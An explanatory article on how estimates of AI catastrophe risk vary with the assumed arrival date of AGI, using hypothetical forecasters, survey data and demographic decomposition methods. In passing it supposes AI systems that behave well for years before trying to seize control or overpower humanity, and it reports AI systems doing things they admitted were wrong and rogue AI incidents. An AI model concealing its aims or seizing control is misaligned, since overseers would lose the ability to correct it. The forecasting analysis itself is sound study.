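# How Forecasters' Estimates of AI Catastrophe Risk Change with the Assumed Arrival Date of Advanced AI

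## Conditional risk, arrival dates and risk curves

Opinion surveys about artificial intelligence (AI) often ask how likely it is that AI will kill most people or permanently take control from humanity. Respondents usually give a percentage and a date, such as "20% by 2100". This answer doesn't show whether they think advanced AI would be more dangerous if it arrived in 2030 than if it arrived in 2060. Someone who gives it may believe that an early arrival would probably end badly and a late one would probably go well, that the danger is the same whenever the technology arrives, or that the danger grows the later it arrives.

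The advanced AI in these forecasts is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work. Some surveys instead use transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution, and some of these surveys define it by a jump in world output. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, including a permanent loss of control to AI.

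### An invented forecaster

Dana, a hypothetical forecaster, divides the future into arrival windows, which are bounded periods in which AGI might arrive. She gives 20% to the years up to 2039, 40% to 2040 through 2065, and 20% to the rest of the century. The remaining 20% is for AGI arriving after that or never. These percentages are her arrival odds, and p(t) is the probability she gives to window t.

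Next, Dana estimates how likely an AI catastrophe is if AGI arrives in each window. This is her conditional risk for that window, r(t) = P(catastrophe | AGI arrives in t). Her conditional risk is 30% for arrival by 2039, 20% for 2040 to 2065 and 10% for 2066 to 2099. Her risk curve plots these numbers against the arrival date, and it slopes downward.

Her fixed-date estimate is the probability she gives to an AI catastrophe by a named year, with no supposition about arrival. For 2100 it comes from multiplying and adding:

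F(2100) = (0.20 × 0.30) + (0.40 × 0.20) + (0.20 × 0.10) = 0.16

In general, F = Σ p(t) × r(t), where the sum runs over the windows before the named year. This formula assumes that only AGI can cause the catastrophe, and that the catastrophe happens in the same window as AGI's arrival. The second assumption matters because if AGI arrived in 2095 and led to a catastrophe in 2105, the catastrophe would count towards Dana's conditional risk but not towards her estimate for 2100.

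Dividing Dana's 16% overall risk by her 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 gives 20%, her average risk given arrival. This is her conditional risk averaged over all arrival dates before 2100, weighted by how likely she thinks each date is. Someone who says "20%" in conversation could mean either an overall risk or an average risk given arrival. Dana's two figures differ only because she thinks AGI may not arrive this century.

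Two more invented forecasters, Femi and Ruth, share Dana's arrival odds but not her curve.

| | Arrival odds | Dana (falling) | Femi (flat) | Ruth (rising) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk if AGI arrives by 2039 | 20% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Risk if AGI arrives 2040–2065 | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Risk if AGI arrives 2066–2099 | 20% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Fixed-date estimate for 2065 | | 14% | 12% | 10% |
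| Fixed-date estimate for 2100 | | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Average risk given arrival before 2100 | | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Dana and Femi would appear to agree if they were asked only about 2100. Asking about 2065 as well reveals a small difference between their risk curves, but only because their arrival odds are the same. Suppose that Sam has a flat curve at 20%, like Femi, and puts 70% on arrival by 2065 and 10% on arrival in the rest of the century. His estimates are 14% for 2065 and 16% for 2100, the same as Dana's, even though her curve falls steeply. Nobody can recover a risk curve from fixed-date estimates without also knowing the arrival odds. For the same reason, a fixed-date estimate can rise when a forecaster changes only the expected arrival dates.

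### What counts as catastrophe, and as AGI

Dana's numbers also depend on her meaning the same thing by "catastrophe" throughout. The word covers very different events in different surveys. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the organisers questioned subject experts and superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a catastrophe had to kill more than 10% of the population within five years. Perhaps nothing in recorded history has done so, as the Black Death killed about 20% of humanity but took decades. "Extinction" meant a human population below 5,000, so a question could resolve as extinction even with a few thousand survivors.

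Neither definition covers a world in which billions of people live in reasonable comfort under AI systems they can never again overrule, though many would call that an existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves rejects defining existential catastrophe as simply human extinction, partly because humanity will inevitably die out eventually.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, treats extinction and disempowerment as a single outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each participant who reached this part of the survey saw one of three questions: one about future AI advances in general, one about human inability to control advanced AI, or one about AI advances within the next 100 years. Only the third produces a fixed-date estimate. The second excludes disasters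 that people cause with AI they fully control.

Answers to the open-ended wording had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. When the audience at a Harvard debate answered an adapted version beforehand, the median was about 50%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests that the tenfold gap could arise because the audience had chosen to attend, the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, and respondents picked from ranges instead of writing a number. It also suggests that AI had advanced in the more than two years between the surveys, which is the only one of these explanations that involves a change in the danger itself.

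The effect of a question's severity threshold on risk estimates is clearest when the same people answer questions with different thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event before the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. For an AI catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the median expert's estimate was between 1% and 5%, depending on how fast AI progressed in the scenario.

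*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected ratings from 272 experts in late 2025. They judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years under business as usual. The gap between these ratings and the earlier 1% to 5% may partly reflect a broader definition of catastrophe, which included a million deaths or $100 billion in financial loss. A large cyberattack could conceivably reach the financial threshold without killing anyone.

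The definition of AGI matters as much, because it affects both the arrival date and the risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review that warns of strong framing effects, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate gave a 50% probability of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116. A looser definition brings arrival forward and will usually lower the conditional risk too, since a weaker system is less able to overpower people.

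That combination can produce a spurious slope. Suppose Dana expects AI that matches a competent office worker in 2035 and AI that outperforms every human expert in 2050, and only the second worries her. One survey defines "AGI" as the first and asks her about the risk if it arrives in 2035, while another defines it as the second and asks about 2050. Taken together, her answers seem to show risk rising with the arrival date, even though she doesn't believe that a later arrival increases risk.

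### One person's curve and differences between people

Even with the definitions fixed, it is easy to confuse two questions, and answering one does not answer the other. The within-person question is whether Dana's own risk estimate changes with the AGI arrival date she assumes. The between-person question is whether people who expect AGI early report more risk than people who expect it late.

Suppose that Pia expects AGI around 2030 and has a flat risk curve at 40%, while Quentin expects it around 2070 and has a flat curve at 5%. A survey of people like them would find a strong correlation between short timelines and high risk estimates, even though neither of them thinks the arrival date affects the risk. Suppose instead that Pia's curve falls from 20% for an early arrival to 10% for a late one, and Quentin's falls from 50% to 40%. Both now believe that early arrival is riskier by ten percentage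 points. But Pia, who expects AGI early, reports a risk near 20%, and Quentin, who expects it late, reports one near 40%, so a survey of people like them would find that short timelines go with low risk estimates.

Forecasters' arrival dates and risk estimates may be correlated for many reasons. Someone who thinks AI research is easier than it looks may expect AGI soon and also expect it to advance beyond human control soon afterwards. Friends also persuade one another. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, who expects an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI progress, in 2027 and says that he is scared. It also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, who is more guarded about the date. She says some evidence "naively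 implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, and if AI progress does accelerate itself in that way, she expects the resulting systems to be able to overpower humanity very easily. The article describes their circle as a small world, in which Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, whom it also quotes. Opinions about dates and danger can spread together through such a group, regardless of how any member thinks an extra decade would change the risk.

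The within-person comparison is therefore the relevant one for judging whether timing matters, but it is not a forecast of what delay would do. Supposing that one learns AGI came early (an evidential supposition) is different from supposing that the date changes while everything it does not affect stays the same (a causal supposition). Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* treats the gap between conditional and causal questions as a known flaw in standard conditional forecasting.

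### When experts expect AGI

The late end of a risk curve matters because recent forecasts show no near-consensus among experts that AGI will arrive within five years. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the LEAP panel's answers to questions about AGI, collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, measured against human performance in 2025. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

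Panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. Assuming a majority does agree by then, the median expert gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The dates 2039, 2050 and 2065 are conditional on agreement before 2100, so the unconditional odds of arrival by each date are its conditional probability multiplied by 80%. That gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with another 20% between 2065 and 2100 and 20% for no agreement this century. Multiplying medians is only approximate, but these are Dana's odds above. About 60% of the probability lies after 2050 or outside the century, so a question only about AGI in 2030 would miss most of what the median expert expects.

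Perhaps few individual experts hold exactly those odds. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and the other half to disagreement between experts.

The AGI question is also worded in terms of what panelists will agree on, and AGI might exist for some years before most of them agreed that it did. The most likely effect is that the panel's dates run somewhat later than its members' dates for the technology itself. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* makes a related complaint about another of the panel's questions, which asked what share of panelists in 2030 would choose "rapid" as the description of AI progress. The panel's report had presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress, but an expert who is sure that 30% of panelists will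 choose "rapid" whatever happens would answer 30% and might still think rapid progress impossible. The organisers corrected their text. A footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's post describes the AGI question differently, as asking when a commercial system first outperforms *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, and it has no limit on cost.

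There are better reasons to suspect that 2050 is too late. Respondents to the same survey forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecasts were between three and four hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

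Some forecasters now give dates that hardly overlap with the panel's. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, roughly when an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. That milestone is narrower than AGI. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, and this milestone is closer to the panel's definition. They were influenced most by METR's estimate, published six months after the panel answered, that progress at Anthropic now runs at about twice its historical pace. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence behind that estimate, so outsiders cannot check it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that real work is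 messier than the benchmarks, and that the length of task AI can handle at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than such forecasts imply.

The panel's median may well move earlier when its organisers next ask, but late arrival would still be relevant, even to the people with the shortest timelines. Lifland and colleagues assume in their 2027 forecast that nobody deliberately slows development by much, but they urge the industry to pause. If it did, and the pause held, AGI could arrive decades later than they now expect.

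## How a fixed-date risk estimate moves when only the arrival odds change

When a forecaster's dates for AGI move, her estimate of catastrophe by a fixed year usually moves too, even if her risk curve stays the same. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained this effect in a 2023 essay, using an example from the researcher Katja Grace. A passenger in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles down the river, and a 10% chance that the waterfall, if it exists, is big enough to kill her. Her overall chance of dying is therefore 8%. She knows that if there is no waterfall, she will see a sign saying so after one mile. She travels the mile without seeing a sign, and her chance of dying rises to 10%. She is right to be more worried, even though she has learned nothing about the waterfall's size.

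### The sum over arrival dates

The formula that gave Dana her 16% assumed that any catastrophe happens in the same window as AGI's arrival. To drop that assumption, replace the conditional risk r(t) with q(t, H), the probability of a catastrophe by year H given that AGI arrives at t:

F(H) = Σ p(t) × q(t, H), for all t up to H

AGI can first arrive on only one date, so the terms for different dates add up. This is an identity, so it holds for anyone with consistent probabilities, whatever they believe about AI. If catastrophe follows soon after arrival, q(t, H) is nearly equal to r(t).

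The sum still leaves out catastrophes from AI that falls short of AGI. Terrorists might, for example, design a pathogen with the help of a system that could not do most human jobs. To include these cases, the forecaster has to add a second part:

P(no AGI by H) × P(AI catastrophe by H | no AGI by H)

A question about "an AI catastrophe by 2100" covers catastrophes in futures with AGI and in futures without it, unless its wording excludes one or the other. When AGI becomes more likely, futures without AGI contribute less to the total risk estimate because the forecaster considers them less likely.

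### One change of dates, three risk curves

Femi, Dana and Ruth are the hypothetical forecasters with flat, falling and rising risk curves. Suppose all three start with a 10% chance that AGI arrives before 2030, 30% for 2030 to 2049, 40% for 2050 to 2099, and 20% for no arrival before 2100. After a run of impressive new models, they change these odds to 40%, 35%, 20% and 5%.

Femi, Dana and Ruth do not change their estimates of how dangerous AGI would be if it arrived in a given window. Femi's conditional risk is 20% for every window. Dana's is 30% for the earliest window, then 20%, then 10%, and Ruth's is 10%, then 20%, then 30%. We also assume for now that any catastrophe would follow soon after arrival.

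Femi used to give a 40% chance to AGI by 2050, so his estimate of catastrophe by 2050 was 0.40 × 0.20, or 8%. He now gives a 75% chance to AGI by 2050, and his estimate is 15%. His estimate for 2100 only goes from 16% to 19%, because he already thought that AGI would probably arrive by then. Dana's estimate for 2100 moves much further:

Before: (0.10 × 0.30) + (0.30 × 0.20) + (0.40 × 0.10) = 0.13

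After: (0.40 × 0.30) + (0.35 × 0.20) + (0.20 × 0.10) = 0.21

| | Femi (flat) | Dana (falling) | Ruth (rising) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk by 2030 | 2% → 8% | 3% → 12% | 1% → 4% |
| Risk by 2050 | 8% → 15% | 9% → 19% | 7% → 11% |
| Risk by 2100 | 16% → 19% | 13% → 21% | 19% → 17% |
| Average risk given arrival before 2100 | 20% → 20% | 16% → 22% | 24% → 18% |

Femi's risk estimate for 2050 nearly doubled only because he now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive by then. If a journalist reported the increase without that explanation, most readers would conclude that he had found new reasons to fear AGI. With a flat curve, the change in a fixed-date estimate equals the conditional risk times the change in the probability of arrival by that date. Femi's probability of arrival rose by 35 percentage points for 2050 but only 15 for 2100, so his 2050 risk estimate rose more.

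Asking for the risk "given AGI" takes the arrival odds out of Femi's answer, which is 20% both times, but not out of Dana's. Her average risk given arrival before 2100 was 13% divided by 80%, or about 16%, and it is now 21% divided by 95%, or about 22%. Her risk estimate for each arrival date hasn't changed, but her answer is an average over those dates, and more of the weight now falls on the early ones, which she considers most dangerous. An interviewer can avoid this problem by asking about AGI that arrives in a stated year or a short window.

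Readers are most likely to misread Ruth's estimates. Her estimate for 2050 rises, but her estimate for 2100 falls because she now thinks the late arrivals that worry her are less likely. Someone who asked her only about 2100 would report that a year of rapid AI progress had made her slightly less worried.

Including AI short of AGI makes a small difference. Suppose Femi sees a 5% chance of a catastrophe from lesser AI by 2100 if AGI doesn't arrive by then. That adds one percentage point to his original estimate for 2100 and a quarter of a point to his revised one, so his original total is 17% and his revised total is about 19%.

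Femi's estimate for 2100 can't exceed 20%, however sure he becomes that AGI is coming, because 20% is the risk he assigns if it does arrive. With a flat curve like his, news about arrival can multiply a fixed-date estimate by at most 1 divided by the original probability of arrival, which for Femi and 2100 is 1/0.80, or 1.25. If the curve slopes, the estimate can't exceed the curve's highest point, which for Dana is 30%.

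Carlsmith describes how people can raise their risk estimates by more than their earlier estimates imply, without noticing. In his example, someone is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a distant prospect, will be "scary smart". She puts the chance of AI doom at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which gives 18% overall. GPT-6 comes out, it is scary smart, and she now feels that doom is 50% likely. Her earlier estimates implied a rise of only two points, to 20%. The other 30 points come from a change in her conditional risk, or how dangerous she thinks such a model is. She may well say that the new model made her more worried, but she had already expected it to be scary smart. Carlsmith thinks he has made this mistake himself, because dangers he accepted in the abstract had not felt real to him.

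### Late arrivals and moving deadlines

The examples so far assume that catastrophe comes quickly or not at all. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) uses Nick Bostrom's term "step risk" for this kind of danger, which spikes during or just after a single event. State risks, such as the risk of an asteroid strike, build up for as long as people are exposed to them. McAleese treats the creation of superintelligent AI as a step risk because afterwards either the catastrophe has happened or a well-behaved superintelligence can prevent other catastrophes.

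But an AI catastrophe might take decades. AI systems could behave well for years before trying to seize control, or people could hand over power to them gradually. Suppose Femi still gives a 20% risk to AGI whenever it arrives, but spreads that risk evenly over the following twenty years, at one percentage point a year. If AGI arrives in 2060, all twenty years fit in before 2100, so his estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 is 20%. If it arrives in 2085, his estimate is 15%, and if it arrives in 2095, it is 5%. His estimate falls steeply with later arrival dates because fewer of the twenty years come before 2100, even though he thinks late AGI is exactly as dangerous as early AGI.

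A question can avoid this by setting the deadline a fixed time after arrival, such as "within twenty years of AGI", or by having no deadline. With a fixed calendar deadline, even a rising curve can appear to fall. The distortion is worst for arrivals shortly before the deadline and disappears for arrivals at least twenty years before it, so a 2100 deadline distorts estimates for arrivals in the 2030s much less than a 2050 deadline does.

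The same cut-off makes fixed-date estimates even more sensitive to changes in arrival dates. Suppose Femi was certain that AGI would arrive in 2045 and is now certain that it will arrive in 2035. His probability of AGI by 2050 is still 100% and his conditional risk is still 20%, but his estimate of catastrophe by 2050 has tripled from 5% to 15%, because there are now 15 years between arrival and the cut-off instead of 5. Anyone who tried to explain the increase by checking only his probability of AGI by 2050 would see no change and wrongly conclude that he now thinks AGI is more dangerous.

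Another of Carlsmith's examples from Grace shows both effects. Someone plans a long drive at 3 pm, with a 10% chance that the trip will be cancelled. Although driving is equally dangerous throughout the day, her probability of a car accident "today" rises slightly as 3 pm approaches and nobody cancels, because the trip is becoming more certain. Once she is on the road, the probability falls because there is less driving left in which to crash.

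Some questions have a deadline that depends on when they are answered. "Within the next ten years" means by 2036 to someone who answers in 2026 and by 2041 to someone who answers in 2031. Suppose that in January 2026 Femi gives a 2% chance of AGI arriving in each year from 2026 to 2035 and a 4% chance in each year from 2036 to 2045. For simplicity, assume that any catastrophe follows AGI immediately. He therefore puts the chance of AGI within ten years at 20%, and his risk of catastrophe over the same period is 20% of that, or 4%.

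Five years pass without AGI. Femi had given it a 10% chance of arriving in that time, so he now divides his remaining probabilities by 0.90. His chance of AGI arriving in the next ten years, 2031 to 2040, becomes (0.10 + 0.20)/0.90, or about 33%. His risk estimate for "the next ten years" has risen from 4% to 6.7%, while his estimate for the fixed date of the end of 2045 has fallen from 12% to 11.1%. Both changes come only from AGI not arriving in those five years, which he had thought likely. His answers to an annual poll would rise if it asked about the next ten years and fall if it asked about 2045.

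"The next hundred years" is a rolling horizon as well, though a few years matter much less over a century than over a decade. The deadline can also shift when one writer quotes another. McAleese takes the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10% as the risk from AI in the 21st century, but Ord made it in 2020 for the following hundred years, so it runs to about 2120. The restated version leaves two fewer decades for AGI to arrive or a slow catastrophe to finish, so strictly it should be lower. The correction would be negligible for someone with short timelines, but it might not be for someone who gave a sizeable chance to arrival after 2080.

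### Separating changed odds from changed risk

People often change their minds about both when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Demographers faced the same problem of separating two causes when they compared death rates. One country may have a higher death rate than another because its population is older, because more of its people die at each age, or both. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published a way to separate the two causes. She split the gap into a part from the different composition of the two groups and a part from their different rates (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025, *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*). A longer version of her method added a third part for the interaction between the two.

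Her method needs only a total that is a weighted sum of rates. *Understanding Differences in Cancer Survival between Populations*, which applies it to survival probabilities among breast cancer patients in Danish regions, points out that it works for probabilities too. A fixed-date risk estimate has the right form if arrival windows take the place of age groups. The arrival odds are then the composition of the population, and the conditional risk in each window is its death rate. Writing Δp and Δr for the changes in the odds and in the conditional risk, the longer version is

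ΔF = Σ Δp × r(old) + Σ p(old) × Δr + Σ Δp × Δr

The sum of Δp × r(old) is how far the estimate would have moved if only the arrival odds had changed. The sum of p(old) × Δr is how far it would have moved if only the conditional risk had changed. The last sum, of Δp × Δr, is the interaction. It arises because a change in the risk of early AGI moves the estimate more when the forecaster has also come to expect early AGI.

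Suppose Dana changes her odds as before, but good results in safety research that same year also reassure her. She lowers her risk for AGI before 2030 from 30% to 20% and her risk for 2050 to 2099 from 10% to 5%, and keeps 20% for the years in between. Her new estimate for 2100 is (0.40 × 0.20) + (0.35 × 0.20) + (0.20 × 0.05), or 16%, up from 13%.

| Arrival window | Odds | Conditional risk | From changed odds | From changed risk | Interaction |
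|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 10% → 40% | 30% → 20% | +9 | −1 | −3 |
| 2030–2049 | 30% → 35% | 20% → 20% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2050–2099 | 40% → 20% | 10% → 5% | −2 | −2 | +1 |
| Total, in percentage points | | | +8 | −3 | −2 |

Her headline estimate rose by three points over the year, even though she became more optimistic about two arrival windows and no more pessimistic about the third. The earlier dates raised it by eight points, and the safety results lowered it by three, or by five if the interaction between the two changes is included.

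Whether to say three or five depends on the order of the changes. If Dana changes her odds first, the odds add eight points and the risk then takes off five. If she changes her conditional risk first, it takes off three points and the odds then add six. Neither order is more correct than the other. Kitagawa's shorter formula avoids the choice by using averages of the old and new values:

ΔF = Σ Δp × (average of old and new r) + Σ Δr × (average of old and new p)

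This shares the interaction equally, so Dana's changed odds contribute +7 and her changed risk −4. *A Decomposition Method Based on a Model of Continuous Change* (Horiuchi, Wilmoth and Pletcher, 2008) removes the interaction by assuming that all the quantities change continuously. If Dana's odds and risks both moved steadily from their old values to their new ones, that method also gives +7 and −4.

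Economists use a more general method called the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder published separately in 1973. It uses regressions to split the wage gap between two groups into a part from the workers' characteristics, such as education, and a part from what the labour market pays for those characteristics. When comparing men and women, Oaxaca interpreted the second part as an estimate of discrimination. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that Kitagawa's method is the special case with a yes-or-no outcome, categorical explanatory variables and an ordinary linear regression. Catastrophe is a yes-or-no outcome and arrival windows are categories, so the two methods give the same result here. Kitagawa's is easier to apply because it needs only the published proportions, not the individual records behind them.

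The split can be wrong if the windows are too wide. In Dana's original change, only her odds moved, and her estimate for 2100 rose from 13% to 21%. With three windows, changed odds account for all eight points. But suppose she had published only her overall chance of AGI by 2100, which went from 80% to 95%, and her average risk given arrival, which went from 16% to 22%. The shorter formula would then attribute about three points to changed odds and about five to changed risk. Those five points come entirely from the shift towards early arrival within the single wide window, but they appear in the calculation as an increase in how dangerous she thinks AGI is.

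The split also doesn't identify causes. If Dana learns of one alarming AI model and concludes both that AGI is close and that its developers can't control it, the formula will divide the change in her risk estimate into two parts, even though the same news caused both.

### Estimates that their authors revised

Splitting a change this way requires the arrival odds and the conditional risk from both before and after it. Few authors publish all four numbers, and some publish only the dates.

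McAleese reports that Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had recently moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. He doesn't give a risk estimate from her, but he offers his own risk curve. He guesses that superintelligent AI created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would lower that risk by about one percentage point. Someone who accepted his curve and treated Cotra's old and new medians as certain arrival dates would have to raise their risk estimate from 22% to 32%.

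Nobody is certain of the arrival date, so the median isn't quite the right number to use. Where the curve is straight, the average risk equals the curve's height at the average arrival date, and a few very late possibilities can pull that average well past the median. McAleese also calls his numbers very uncertain. The ten points don't measure Cotra's own view of the danger, because the curve is McAleese's and describes superintelligence, a higher bar than transformative AI. She would have had to publish her conditional risk for at least 2040 and 2050 to show what her revision implied for her own risk estimate.

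In April 2021, Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5% (5.1% before rounding), the product of six probabilities. The first, the arrival odds, was a 65% chance that by 2070 it would become possible and affordable to build AI agents that can plan strategically and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research. In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10% without giving new values for the six probabilities, including the arrival odds.

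His average risk given that such systems become possible by 2070 was 7.9% (5.1% divided by 0.65). If he had become certain that they would, and had changed nothing else, his estimate would have risen only to 7.9%. His new estimate was above 10%, so his average risk given arrival must have gone up. It rose to more than 15% if his arrival odds stayed at 65%, and to more than 10% even if they rose to 100%. If the new estimate was exactly 10%, changed arrival odds account for at most 3.1 of the 4.9 points under the shorter formula.

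The published numbers can't rule out that only Carlsmith's timelines changed. He treated everything before 2070 as one window, so his average could have gone up just because he came to expect the systems sooner and thought early ones more dangerous. His own account in the 2023 essay points to a real change in conditional risk. Soon after publishing the report, he noticed it implied a roughly 92% chance of coming through safely if such machines existed. When he imagined facing a machine that surpassed humans in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be "more than 8% scared". He doesn't mention a change in his timelines as the reason. This is good evidence of what he thinks changed his mind, though people can misremember their reasons. Settling the matter would require a new figure to replace the 65%, and his risk estimates for AI arriving in, say, 2035 and 2065, both before and after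 the revision.

The 7.9% also depends on what counts as arrival. The 65% was the chance that such systems would become possible and affordable, and he gave an 80% chance that, if they did, people would have strong incentives to build them. Conditional on both, the original risk was 9.9%. His estimate also covered only catastrophes by 2070, which left systems that arrived in the late 2060s just a year or two to cause one, so his risk with no deadline would have been higher. He warned at the time that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood, a wider range than the change from 5% to just over 10%.

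In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), the blogger Liam Robins estimates his P(doom), slang for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe. He assigns probabilities to a list of claims that would each undermine the case for doom, then combines them into what he calls his inside view. Between mid-2025 and August 2026, his probability for "AGI isn't coming soon" fell from 15% to 5%, and his inside view rose from 37.5% to 42.2%.

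If every route to doom in his model requires AGI to come soon, as the list suggests, then dividing his inside-view estimate by the arrival odds (0.85 in 2025 and 0.95 now) gives his average risk given arrival. That risk was 44.1% in 2025 and is 44.4% now. The higher arrival odds account for about 4.4 points of the 4.7-point rise in his inside view, and the higher risk given arrival accounts for about 0.3.

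The second number is small because two changes in Robins's views almost cancelled out. He halved his probability that intelligence brings moral goodness, from 30% to 15%, partly because increasingly capable AI systems had done things that they admitted were wrong. But he raised his probability that humans would identify a rogue AI and stop it in time, from 20% to 30%, because he had seen several alarming but limited incidents, and governments and AI companies were reacting to them.

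His headline estimate went up by a factor of five, from 3.38% to 17.42%, and very little of that has to do with AGI's date or its dangers. In 2025 Robins had divided his inside view by more than ten, to allow for superforecasters' low estimates, the apparent calm of AI developers and officials, and the poor record of past predictions of doom. He now thinks that was a mistake. His new formula gives 40% of the weight to his inside view and 60% to the superforecasters' median for 2050, which is 0.88% for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity:

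(0.40 × 42.22%) + (0.60 × 0.88%) = 17.42%

Putting Robins's old inside view of 37.5% into the new formula gives 15.5%. So about 12 of the 14 points of the rise come from his decision to trust other people less, and fewer than two come from the change in his inside view. Robins also attributes most of the rise to that decision.

His numbers still don't show whether he thinks the risk depends on when AGI arrives. He gives a single chance of doom for all arrivals that count as "soon" and doesn't say what year that runs to, though he writes that AGI will most likely exist by 2040. If he believed that AGI in 2028 would be much more dangerous than AGI in 2038, his average of 44% could have stayed the same while he moved his expected arrival dates closer and lowered his risk for each date. To rule that out, he would have to publish his risk for two separate arrival dates in each year's estimate.

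### How to read a changed estimate

1. Check that both estimates are about the same event and the same final year. Convert phrases like "the next ten years" into calendar years, and find out whether AI short of AGI counts.
2. Look for changes in how the author combines different people's views. If the author now gives less weight to superforecasters, for example, apply the new weights to the old inputs and see how much of the change remains.
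3. Divide the old estimate by the old probability of AGI by the final year. If the new estimate is higher than the result, then the author's average risk given arrival has gone up, whatever happened to the arrival odds.
4. If the author gives the new probability of arrival too, divide the new estimate by it and compare the two averages. A difference may mean that the author thinks AGI has become more dangerous, or only that the expected dates have moved along a sloping curve.
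5. To tell which, find the author's risk for AGI that arrives in one particular year, before and after the change. Make sure that the question left the same amount of time after arrival for a catastrophe to happen.
6. If the author gives odds and conditional risks for several windows both times, use Kitagawa's formula to split the change. If not, ask the author one question, with no deadline for the catastrophe: "If AGI arrived in 2035, how likely would a catastrophe be, and what would you have said last year?"

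## How the question can be worded

A forecaster asked "If AGI arrived in 2035, how likely would a catastrophe be?" has to decide what counts as AGI, how long after 2035 a catastrophe would still count, and why AGI came in 2035 and not some other year. Two forecasters with identical views can decide these things differently and so give different answers.

### "By" a year, or within a window

A question about the risk from AGI that arrives "by 2070" covers arrival in 2028 as well as in 2069. The answer is therefore an average of the respondent's risk estimates for each possible arrival year, weighted by how likely she thinks AGI is to arrive in that year.

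Suppose Ines and Karl have the same risk curve and both give a 60% chance of AGI by 2070. They disagree only about when before 2070 it is likely to arrive.

| Arrival window | Conditional risk (both) | Ines's odds | Karl's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 30% | 40% | 5% |
| 2040–2054 | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| 2055–2070 | 10% | 5% | 40% |
| Answer to "if AGI arrives by 2070" | | 26% | 14% |

Ines's answer is (0.40 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.10)/0.60, or 26%. Anyone who saw only the two answers would think she considers AGI nearly twice as dangerous as Karl does.

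A series of "by" questions also flattens the curve. Ines would answer 30% for "by 2039" and 26% for "by 2070", a drop of four points, although her curve falls by twenty. The drop is smaller because most of the futures she counts for "by 2070" also count for "by 2039".

An interviewer can fix this by stating both ends of the window: "If AGI first arrives between 2055 and 2070, how likely is an AI catastrophe?" Ines and Karl would both say 10%. Forecasters still average over the years in a wide window, which the interviewer can prevent by naming a single year. But combining the answers into a total risk still requires the odds of arrival for whole windows.

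### How late a catastrophe can come

If the question asks about catastrophe by a fixed date such as 2100, advanced AI that arrives late has less time to cause one before the deadline. But the answers for different arrival dates can be combined directly into an overall estimate of risk by that date, which is the form in which many people publish theirs.

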